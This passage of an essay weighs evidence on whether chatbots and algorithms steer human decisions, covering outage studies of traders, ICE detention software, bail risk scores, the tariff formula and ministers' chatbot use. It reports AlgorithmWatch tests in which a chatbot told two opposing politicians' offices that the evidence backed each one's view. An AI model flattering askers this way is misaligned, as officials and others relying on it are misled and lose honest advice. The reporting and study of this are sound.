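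### Offices and programmers

Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without chatbots and keep a diary. Some tasks took participants much longer than they had expected. They put off work until the study ended, dropped some tasks or accepted lower quality, as when a graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Some also felt the results were more fully their own. Because the study had only ten participants, all chosen for scoring high on a dependence scale, it can show what dependence looks like but not how common it is.

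Dependence on AI can undermine the test itself. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into selection problems when it tried to compare developers working with and without AI tools. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers were no longer willing to do the work without AI. The comparison therefore misses the people who rely on the tools most and will tend to understate their reliance.

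People also find ways around an absence. Kreitmeir and Raschky, cited by Bertomeu and colleagues, found that coders' output in Italy dipped during the ban and recovered after a few days, while searches for software that disguises a user's location rose. No comparable study of government offices seems to exist yet, though researchers could match an outage log with the dates and contents of officials' decisions.

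### Dependence is not control

This evidence shows that people depend on chatbots for some of their work, but not that chatbots decide what people do. The same is true of electricity. Chong cites earlier research which found that share trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. Traders depended on the electricity company, but the company had no say in which shares they bought.

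Dependence concerns what happens when a person or system is absent, while control concerns what would happen if the person wanted something else or the system's output were different. If an adviser recommends a contractor and the minister signs, the adviser controls the choice only if the minister would also have signed for a different contractor had the adviser recommended one. Removing the adviser can't settle that, because the minister might just take longer to reach the same decision.

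A leader's death differs slightly from a chatbot outage because a successor takes over. The changes in economic growth in Jones and Olken's data are therefore evidence that it matters who governs. During an outage, users either go without or use a rival product.

He's results on prices concern how people traded as well as how much, but the calmer trading without ChatGPT could mean only that its users are excitable traders. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*, found much the same pattern during outages at Robinhood, a brokerage app that passes on its customers' orders but doesn't choose them. Trading in shares popular with retail investors became more liquid and less volatile. Outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effects, so what changes in the market depends on which customers drop out.

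Shares move together less during chatbot outages, which is somewhat better evidence of influence because shared advice would produce this pattern. But so would a tool that helps thousands of people read the same headline within a few minutes and reach their own conclusions. One researcher did not see users' questions or ChatGPT's answers. Another also found no significant change in the imbalance between retail buy and sell orders.

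### Measuring direction

To test for control, researchers need to know what the chatbot advised. Cheng, Hu and Li come closest to this in *When Machines Disagree* (2026). They gave six chatbots the same 2023 and 2024 news headlines about US companies and asked each whether the news was good or bad for the share price. The answers often differed. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, the models from OpenAI and Google rated the news bad for the next day's price, while the other four rated it good.

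Shares on which the chatbots disagreed more did slightly worse over the following week, and this link shrank by 67% during ChatGPT outages. This connects prices to the content of the answers as well as to whether the service was running, which the other outage studies don't do. It doesn't test whether prices moved the way ChatGPT's answers pointed, because the study measured how much the chatbots disagreed, not which side ChatGPT took. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, and real investors may ask different questions.

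The same data could support a sharper test of control. It would use only headlines on which ChatGPT and its rivals disagree, and measure the share of retail orders that are purchases.

| Headlines | ChatGPT working | ChatGPT down |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT rates the news good, rivals rate it bad | 55% purchases | 50% purchases |
| ChatGPT rates the news bad, rivals rate it good | 45% purchases | 50% purchases |

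Here investors lean 5 points towards ChatGPT's view when they can consult it, and not at all when they can't. A power cut would reduce the number of orders in both rows without changing either percentage. Using only disputed headlines matters because on the others ChatGPT may be right, and investors could have reached the same view by reading the news themselves.

Researchers would also want to see investors' conversations with the chatbot, because an investor who has already decided to sell may ask for reasons to sell, and the chatbot's answer will then match the trade without having caused it. A study by Ecker and colleagues reportedly found, across a large set of real queries, that the overall tone of the answers was correlated with the same day's returns, but good news could produce both a positive tone and higher returns. Researchers would have stronger evidence if the answers changed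 while everything else stayed the same, as happens when an operator changes a system's settings.

### When a rival chatbot is one tab away

When one chatbot goes offline, users can move to another. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose by 109% and for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). One of the ten diary-keepers in South Korea preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok rather than ask a colleague.

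Suppose trading would fall by 20% if every chatbot disappeared, but 70% of ChatGPT's users switch to an equally good rival within minutes of an outage. The outage will then reduce trading by only 6% (0.3 × 20%). If everyone switches, trading won't fall at all, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that investors don't rely on chatbots. This is less of a problem for the tests from early 2023, because people had fewer alternatives. Google's rival chatbot did not reach Europe until July of that year, after Italy had lifted its ban.

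Switching between chatbots hides their control over decisions, just as similar successors hid leaders' influence from Jones and Olken. If all the chatbots recommend the same thing, their advice could determine a decision even though removing any one of them would change nothing. How similar their answers are depends on the task. The six chatbots often disagreed about headlines, but *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI traders from three model families all pushed prices towards fair value, so swapping one family for another would not have changed the direction of trade.

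Outages that hit several providers at once avoid this problem. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that Lu, Xu and Vulicevic separate these from outages of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini alone, using data from March 2023 to November 2025. Researchers will have more cases to study, as IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports 51 days of severe disruption to major AI and cloud services in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier.

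But when several chatbots go down together, the fault often lies in something they share, such as a cloud provider. In November 2025 a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services around the world. If trading or office work slows on such a day, researchers can't easily tell whether the loss of the chatbots or of the other services caused it.

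## Detention software at ICE and risk scores in bail courts

Changing a system's recommendations tests its control more directly than switching it off. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, made such a change to its detention software in June 2017, though not as an experiment.

When ICE arrests someone, an officer decides within 48 hours whether to hold the person while the immigration courts consider the case. Congress has made detention mandatory for some groups, such as people convicted of certain crimes. For everyone else, officers must judge case by case how dangerous the person is to the public and how likely they are to abscond. Since 2013 a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has scored both risks and recommended what to do. An officer who disagrees must give reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

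The program originally chose among four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but offer bond (a deposit that buys release), release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in February 2015. On 5 June 2017 it removed the release option and made the program refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. From then on, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers and supervisors kept their legal power to release people. The change became widely known only in 2018, when Reuters reported it.

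Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the change cut releases, with or without bond, from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers received recommendations to detain more often but became only slightly more likely to override them. When officers ordered a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

### Measuring a jump at a date

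Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which is the estimator from the close-election studies with the calendar date in place of the vote margin. People arrested on 2 June and 8 June should be much alike, so if releases drop suddenly on 5 June, the new software is the obvious explanation.

A date is a less reliable cutoff than a tied vote. Thousands of close races happen in different places and years, but Hausman's study relies on a single date, 5 June 2017, and anything else that changed that day could have produced the same jump. ICE changed several things at once, including how the program scored flight risk, so Hausman can't tell how much of the effect came from the scores and how much from the recommendations.

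Slow trends can also look like jumps. Catherine Hausman (not the Hausman who studied ICE) and David Rapson point out in *Regression Discontinuity in Time* that many studies of this kind use observations far from the date of the change. If the release rate was already falling by half a percentage point a month for some other reason, the average for the six months after the change would be 3 points lower than the average for the six months before, even if the software did nothing. Researchers therefore have to model the trend correctly or use only cases decided close to the date. The second option is easier at an agency that decides many cases every day.

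*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found such a trend in 33,413 cases from the New York area. For people the program rated a low risk to public safety, officers went against its recommendation in about 15% of decisions in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. President Trump had issued an executive order on immigration enforcement in January, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had told officers in February to treat all immigration violations alike. Officers in New York were therefore already turning against release before the software changed. But even in May they followed the program in most of these cases, so the change could still make a difference.

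The mix of people ICE arrested also changed, but this probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. According to a lawsuit against ICE's New York office, quoted in The Intercept (2020), the share of people released should have risen after 2017 because more of those arrested qualified for release.

### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of cases in which a person departs from a system's recommendation. ICE has said it uses this rate to judge how well its program works. Officers overrode nearly 22% of the program's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after ICE edited it in 2014, according to Boing Boing (2018). Koulish and Evans think ICE rewrote the program to suit the officers, so the drop may not mean that officers had come to trust it.

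These invented figures show why the rate is ambiguous. Out of 100 people, the program recommends releasing 20. Officers release 8 of those 20 and nobody the program would detain.

| Version of the program | Recommends releasing | Officers release | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 8 | 12% |
| Edited to match what officers already do | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| "Release" removed | 0 | 4 | 4% |

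Both edits lower the override rate. The edit that matches officers' habits changes no one's outcome, while the other halves the number of people released. A researcher with only the override rates would think the first edit had increased the program's influence.

It also matters which recommendations people override. ICE officers rejected well over half of the program's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have followed a program's detention advice so closely. He suggests that officers may comply because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

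### Bail judges and the program's cutoff

In the United States, a judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The program there rates the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for all defendants rated 6.

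The release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points at the line where the recommendation switches from release to detain. Across all cases, judges released 88% of the people the program would release and 54% of those it would detain. Most of that 34-point gap probably reflects differences between defendants that judges would have acted on anyway. The recommendation may not explain all of the 14-point drop either, because the score on the judge's report changes from 5 to 6 at the same line.

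Judges overrode 18% of recommendations. Unlike ICE officers, they were much more likely to reject advice to detain than advice to release. But the program recommended release in about 84% of cases, so judges detained people against its advice about as often as they released people against it. Hausman also cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, in which the program advised judges on whether to divert offenders from prison.

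| Who decided | Overrode lenient recommendations | Overrode harsh recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Sentencing judges | 57% | 27% |

The sentencing figures are harder to interpret as evidence of judges' mistakes or independence. Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues note that sentencing judges may pursue several aims. A program that predicts reoffending addresses only one of those aims.

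Angelova and colleagues also asked whether judges improved on the program when they overrode it. A judge may override because she wants to release more or fewer people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, they compared each judge with the program at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the rate of misconduct among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the program had released the same number, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested again. If the program's 80 would have included 14 such people (17.5%), the judge's choices made the rate 2.5 points worse.

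Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge did, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

One study of bail decisions found that 90% of judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and that misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random. The 10% who beat the program overrode it about as often as everyone else, so the override rate can't show which judges improve on it. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

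These findings are about accuracy, and a judge who overrides the program badly still decides who goes to jail. But they could later affect who holds power, because they give governments a reason to restrict judges' discretion. Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating the decisions could substantially reduce misconduct.

Judges in this city generally decide before the hearing, based on a report by the pretrial services agency, and most hearings last less than five minutes. The agency's staff therefore choose much of what a judge knows about a defendant. They can also recommend departing from the program, which they did in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Override rates don't measure how much judges depend on the report, because a judge can reject the program's recommendation and still rely heavily on it.

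### The recommendation without the score

A risk score is a prediction, and a recommendation adds a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Most courts introduce both together, so their effects are hard to separate. Kentucky introduced them at different times, and Albright (2025) used that gap to study their effects separately in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Kentucky's checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. During a short phone call, a court employee could tell the judge whether that meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). From June 2011, a state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the scores were calculated the same way as before. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

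The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share of high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between risk scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.

The recommendation explains only part of that jump. Checklist scores change in larger steps than vote margins, and about 60% of the people just above the line had a felony conviction, compared with 40% just below. Judges were also told that one group was "high" risk and the other "moderate". Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was already 6.5 points. Subtracting those points leaves 6.2 for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate just above the line. The 6.5-point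 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from less than three months of data. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. Allowing for that, the recommendation raised lenient decisions in cases near the line by 30% to 40%.

If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this one should have done nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it protected them from blame. In the model, a judge sets money bail if

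$$\frac{c_d}{c_m} < \frac{p_m}{p_d},$$

where $c_d$ is what it costs the judge to have detained someone, $c_m$ is the blame if a person released without money bail commits a crime or disappears, $p_m$ is the chance of that, and $p_d$ is the chance that a defendant who has to pay bail stays in jail. Suppose $p_m$ is 0.1, $p_d$ is 0.5, $c_d$ is 1 and $c_m$ is 6. Release without bail has an expected cost of 0.6 to the judge and money bail 0.5, so the judge demands money. If an official recommendation cuts the blame from 6 to 4, the cost of release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, with the same view of the risk as before.

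The best evidence for this comes from defendants charged with misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 points. But other motives could produce the same result. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature and they thought they should respect its wishes, or because overriding it took slightly more effort.

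Kentucky's lawmakers chose the risk-score cutoff for recommending release without money bail. Before the law, judges had released 32% of defendants this way, and the new recommendation covered 90%. A cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing, without changing the predictions. If judges follow the recommendation, whoever sets the cutoff decides roughly how many defendants are released without money bail.

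### Deference, agreement and protection from blame

Officials who follow a recommendation may be deferring to it, agreeing with it or using it to shield themselves from blame. Their decisions look identical in the records, but how they would respond to a different recommendation depends on their reason for following it.

| Why the official follows | If the recommendation changed and the case did not | Who mainly determines the outcome |
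|---|---|---|
| Deference: the official trusts the system's judgement | The decision would change | Whoever sets the recommendation |
| Agreement: the official had reached the same view | The decision would stay the same | The official |
| Protection from blame: following is safer | The decision would change in close cases | Both |

Randomly withholding a program's recommendations can show how often a judge who seems to follow them would have made the same decision anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program recommended either cash bail or release on a signature in 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of them. The judge went against the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points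 (standard error 2.0), so the judge and the program would have agreed in most cases anyway. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

The trial can't distinguish the effect of deference to the program from the effect of being protected from blame, because withholding the recommendation removes both. It may also understate the influence a program would have in daily use. Only one judge took part, so the same person decided cases with and without the recommendation. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people who like to be consistent may ignore advice they receive only some of the time. Suppose a judge starts relying on a program only after seeing its advice in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows the advice in half of cases will find no effect, even though the program would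 have a large effect in a court that used it for every case.

In Dane County, the program alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges do worse than a program, because they compared judges and program at the same release rate, while the Wisconsin comparison includes the effect of the program's stricter cutoff. A program can rank people well and still be too harsh because of where someone set the cutoff.

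Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose. It too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Because the judge never saw its answers, the exercise measures how well a language model would decide but doesn't show whether a judge would follow one.

A software fault in a child-protection office created the situation in the table, where the advice changes for the same case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the program had been miscalculating some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,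 Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the correct scores.

The program did influence the workers. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the cases with the highest assessed risk, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But they evidently also noticed things the score missed. Cases whose displayed score was too low were more likely to get an investigation than cases with correct scores, and those investigations more often led to help for the family. The workers still had the call itself and the full records, and many had done the job before the program existed.

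Workers may have deferred to the program when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. They investigated a higher share of the cases that wrongly triggered this requirement, but there were only 41 of them and the difference could be due to chance. The errors were also not random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so there were few chances to see how workers respond to badly wrong advice.

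### Who gained power at ICE

By Dahl's measure, the setting of ICE's software had power over detention, because changing it halved the release rate. But the software had no preference about detention, and its managers chose the setting. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release recommendation so that ICE would comply with the president's executive order, which called for an end to "catch and release".

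Those managers could have sent officers a memo telling them to detain everyone, but that would have openly conflicted with the requirement to judge each case separately. Editing the software had nearly the same result and left that requirement in place. Koulish and Evans found that by 2018 officers in New York were detaining practically everyone rated low-risk for both danger and flight. Hausman compares the change to one in New York City's police department, where requiring more paperwork for street stops reduced their number.

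Koulish and Evans put more emphasis on the officers. Because ICE treated overrides as a sign that the program was faulty, officers who kept rejecting its advice to release people were in effect pushing ICE to change it. On this view, the 2017 edit made official what officers had begun doing in February. That can't be the whole explanation, because if officers had already been detaining everyone they wanted to detain, releases would not have halved when ICE removed the program's option to recommend release.

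The officers' preferences probably limited what the managers could achieve. Officers had rejected more than half of the recommendations to release, so an edit favouring release would probably have changed fewer decisions. A researcher could test this if ICE restored the option to recommend release. Until then, the evidence shows that the managers could push officers further in a direction many already favoured, and it is weaker evidence that they could have made officers do the opposite.

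Officers may also have complied without trusting the program. An officer who wanted to release someone after June 2017 had to explain the decision in writing to a supervisor, who had become more likely to reverse it. If that is why releases fell, the software mattered because it set the default that officers had to argue against, and the people who chose that default and the supervisors who enforced it gained power.

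Researchers could date this shift because the records ICE released after freedom-of-information requests include the software version used in each case. Without the version numbers, an outside researcher would have seen officers agreeing with their software both before and after the change. The Allegheny study was possible because the county disclosed its own error, which Fogliato and colleagues say few organisations do.

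## Chatbots in government offices

ICE recorded which version of its software each officer used, but officials who consult a chatbot usually leave no such record. No date or cutoff separates those who use one from those who don't, either. Researchers who want to know whether chatbots influence governments have to look for traces in policies, in the wording of official documents and in the few conversations that become public.

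### A tariff formula that chatbots also suggest

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from dozens of countries. About two hours later, Confino (2025) reports, the journalist James Surowiecki had worked out how the administration set the rates. For each country the tariff was

$$t = \max\left(10\%,\ \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m - x}{m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the value of US imports from the country and $x$ the value of US exports to it. If the United States buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the deficit is 60% of imports and the tariff is 30%. The US trade representative's office published a version with two more terms, both measures of how trade responds to prices. It set one at 4 and the other at 0.25, so they multiply to 1 and change nothing, as Axios explained in *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025).

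Users of the social network X then noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok would all suggest a version of this formula. The technology site The Verge tried the chatbots too, and its results largely matched the White House's method, according to Fortune (2025).

The match is some evidence that an aide asked a chatbot. The formula probably didn't come from a textbook. The economist Oren Ziv told ABC News (2025) that 99% of trade economists had never seen one like it. Nobody has claimed to have written it, either. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the White House credited its Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman replied that the president had chosen the formula.

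But an aide could easily have arrived at the formula without a chatbot. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) notes that it closely resembles a method that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro published during the first term. Chatbots learn from published text, so they and the White House may have drawn on the same sources. Anyone who wants a percentage that rises with the trade deficit is also likely to divide the deficit by something, and imports are the obvious choice.

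People asked the chatbots leading questions. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* quotes a widely shared prompt, written after the announcement, that already asked for a minimum tariff of 10%.

The match is stronger evidence that an aide took the formula from a chatbot if people without one would rarely propose it, but nobody has measured how often they would. Suppose aides who ask a chatbot get this formula 80% of the time, and a reader initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an aide did so. The match raises that chance to one in three if other aides would propose the formula 40% of the time, and to two in three if they would propose it only 10% of the time.

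Researchers could have measured it in advance. Trump signed a memorandum on reciprocal tariffs on 13 February 2025, according to USTR, the trade representative's office, so they had almost seven weeks before the announcement. They could have asked each leading chatbot for a tariff formula many times, in several wordings, and saved the answers with dates and model versions. Answers saved before an announcement can't reflect news about it, and nobody can adjust the question to fit the result. In the same weeks, they could have asked trade specialists to propose formulas without using a chatbot, which would have supplied the missing figure.

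One policy would still prove little. A better test would cover dozens of decisions that a government has said it will make, and count only those on which the chatbots favour one option and the specialists another. If the government sided with the chatbots on 30 out of 40 such decisions, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Oddities that appear in both the chatbots' answers and the government's decisions would be especially strong evidence, just as two pupils making the same mistake suggests copying. But officials might have read the same obscure source that the chatbots had trained on, and only the officials' own chatbot conversations could rule that out.

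Proof that an aide had used a chatbot would also not show how much power the chatbot had. According to The Washington Post, aides from several agencies drew up a list of options, some more sophisticated than the one Trump personally chose less than three hours before the announcement. At most, then, a chatbot supplied one of the options. Under Dahl's test, its power would depend on whether that option would have been on the list anyway, and Navarro's earlier method suggests that it might have been.

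### What ministers ask

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026) looks for more direct evidence. Its publisher, AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation in Germany and Switzerland, asked German ministries for the prompts that ministers had typed into chatbots.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots, Claude in particular, for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would give the chatbot his ideas, ask it to organise them and add two or three more, think about the result and try again, usually four or five times. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots at all in his capacity as minister. The two statements are consistent only if this use was not part of his work as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister.

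After a freedom-of-information request from the magazine *New Scientist*, the British government published seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. He had asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

These cases show that ministers use chatbots, but they are poor evidence of how much. Wildberger volunteered his account, and ministers who rely on chatbots more heavily may not disclose it. Kyle's questions are the kind a minister might once have asked a junior aide or a search engine. His question about small businesses could matter most, because how a problem is explained to a minister influences which remedies seem sensible.

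AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots answer questions an official might ask. One test prompt contained two emails that a policy analyst had supposedly received before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, a conservative who is now chancellor. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and told Merz's office that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It gave "medium" confidence both times.

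AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But Esken's email also expressed support for strong rules, while Merz's expressed worry about their cost, so the test can't separate the effect of a politician's name from that of an opinion in the question. The prompt also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch says that other, similar changes made no difference, and that its tests were too small to show how often such reversals happen.

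A second test changed only the source of an argument in favour of nuclear power. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead give an argument more weight if it came from someone who usually disagreed with it.

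If chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, they may have less power over ministers than one might infer from how many hours ministers use them. A minister who already wants light regulation would be told that the evidence supports it. The decision would stay the same, but the minister would lose the benefit of an adviser who might have objected. As with investors who ask a chatbot for reasons to sell, agreement between the minister and the chatbot wouldn't show who influenced whom.

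### How much official text chatbots write

Published documents are much easier to obtain than chatbot conversations. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", so researchers can use the frequency of those words to estimate how many documents people wrote with a chatbot's help. This method works on large collections of texts but can't show whether a chatbot helped write any particular one.

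Let $q$ be the share of documents that contain a given word, $p_h$ the share that would contain it if nobody used chatbots, $p_m$ the share among documents written with a chatbot's help, and $\beta$ the share of documents written that way. Then

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{q - p_h}{p_m - p_h}.$$

Researchers can count $q$, and they estimate $p_h$ by extending the trend from before ChatGPT. $p_m$ is harder to estimate. One way is to have a language model write similar documents and count the words in those, which is roughly what Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. The result then depends on the choice of model and prompts. Two studies that used this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%.

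A newer method, from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), avoids the problem by using the fact that $p_m$ can't be more than 1, so $\beta$ must be at least $(q - p_h)/(1 - p_h)$. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%, so chatbots had a part in at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of them. Holzwarth and colleagues then count papers that contain any of a large set of words that, like "these", appear more often than expected. Almost every paper written with a chatbot's help contains at least one, so the minimum comes close to the true figure. By this method, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of chatbot-assisted writing by the end of 2025. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the pre-chatbot trend, which becomes less certain each year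 as people pick up words that chatbots overuse or learn to avoid them.

For official documents, the newest estimates use other methods:

- Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before 2022 and on versions that language models had written from summaries of them.
- Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 US and Chinese government documents through Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker helped fund the study.
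- Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, counted em-dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Chatbots often use this long dash, while American press style puts spaces around it.

The rows below measure different things, so the percentages can't be compared with each other.

| Documents | Measure | Before chatbots or early on | Latest |
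|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations press releases | Text that a model wrote or heavily edited | 2.5% (false alarms) | 13.7% (late 2024) |
| UK written statements | At least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (early 2026) |
| Swedish parliamentary motions | At least one paragraph flagged | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |
| US government documents | Average share of text flagged | Near 0 (2021) | 5% (early 2026) |
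| Chinese government documents | Average share of text flagged | Near 0 (2021) | 7% (early 2026) |
| US congressional press releases | At least one unspaced em-dash | About 13% (2021–23) | 24.8% (2025) |

The United Nations figure of 13.7% comes from Liang and colleagues. Their method overestimated the share of model-written text by about 3 percentage points on test collections where the share was known, which suggests a true share near 11%. But the method would miss model-written text that people had edited heavily.

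The British and Swedish figures fall to 2.1% and 6.5% under a stricter test, in which the classifier classifies each document as a whole. That test produced only one false alarm in each country in the first period. None of the documents disclosed chatbot use.

Em-dash use in congressional press releases barely increased until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and then doubled. A new Congress also took office that January, and new staff may have brought a different style. The increase was the same in the 224 offices that were there throughout, so the new Congress is less likely to be the whole explanation, although staff change within offices too. Czuma calls the finding exploratory because one of his checks, for dashes left over from the standard heading, exceeded the limit he had set in advance.

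### Wording is not content

Estimates of chatbot use based on wording don't show whether chatbots influence decisions. If an official has already decided to refuse a grant and asks a chatbot to make the refusal letter more polite, the estimate will count the letter because it contains many words typical of chatbots, although the chatbot had no influence on the decision. If another official asks a chatbot which of three applicants deserves the grant, follows its advice and writes the letter by hand, the estimate will miss the chatbot's role because the wording is the official's own.

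Much of the use that researchers detect seems to be of the first kind. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers show signs of chatbot use, compared with 37% of those from mainly English-speaking countries. We would expect that gap if many authors used chatbots to correct their English.

In the US documents, Atkinson and O'Bryan found the most AI-written text in an army journal and in news from a defence research agency, which mostly describe work others have already done. They found no sign of it in releases from the White House science office or in documents about AI in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The science office published only five of the sampled documents in 2026, so its result means little. The Federal Register had 86, so its result is better evidence that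 officials weren't pasting a chatbot's text into rules about AI, though they may still have asked a chatbot what the rules should say.

In China the pattern was closer to the reverse. Two of the highest rates were at the internet regulator (13%) and the science ministry (11%), both of which help make policy. But independent evidence on how well the detector works on Chinese text is limited, so the comparison between the two countries is weak.

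Researchers could use wording to decide where to look for changes in content. If congressional offices that suddenly adopted the chatbots' style also began to use the same arguments, while other offices did not, that would be better evidence of influence than the style alone. This test would resemble the difference-in-differences comparisons in earlier sections, with the start of chatbot use as the event.

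### How far users hand over judgement

Conversations contain what documents leave out, namely what a person asked for and what the chatbot answered. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes it. An automated tool that protects users' privacy rated each conversation for three kinds of risk:

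- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to believe something false.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves a moral judgement to the chatbot, for instance whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a decision or action that depends on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe reality distortion, the most common kind of severe case, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of these conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges, and users appeared to send them almost unchanged.

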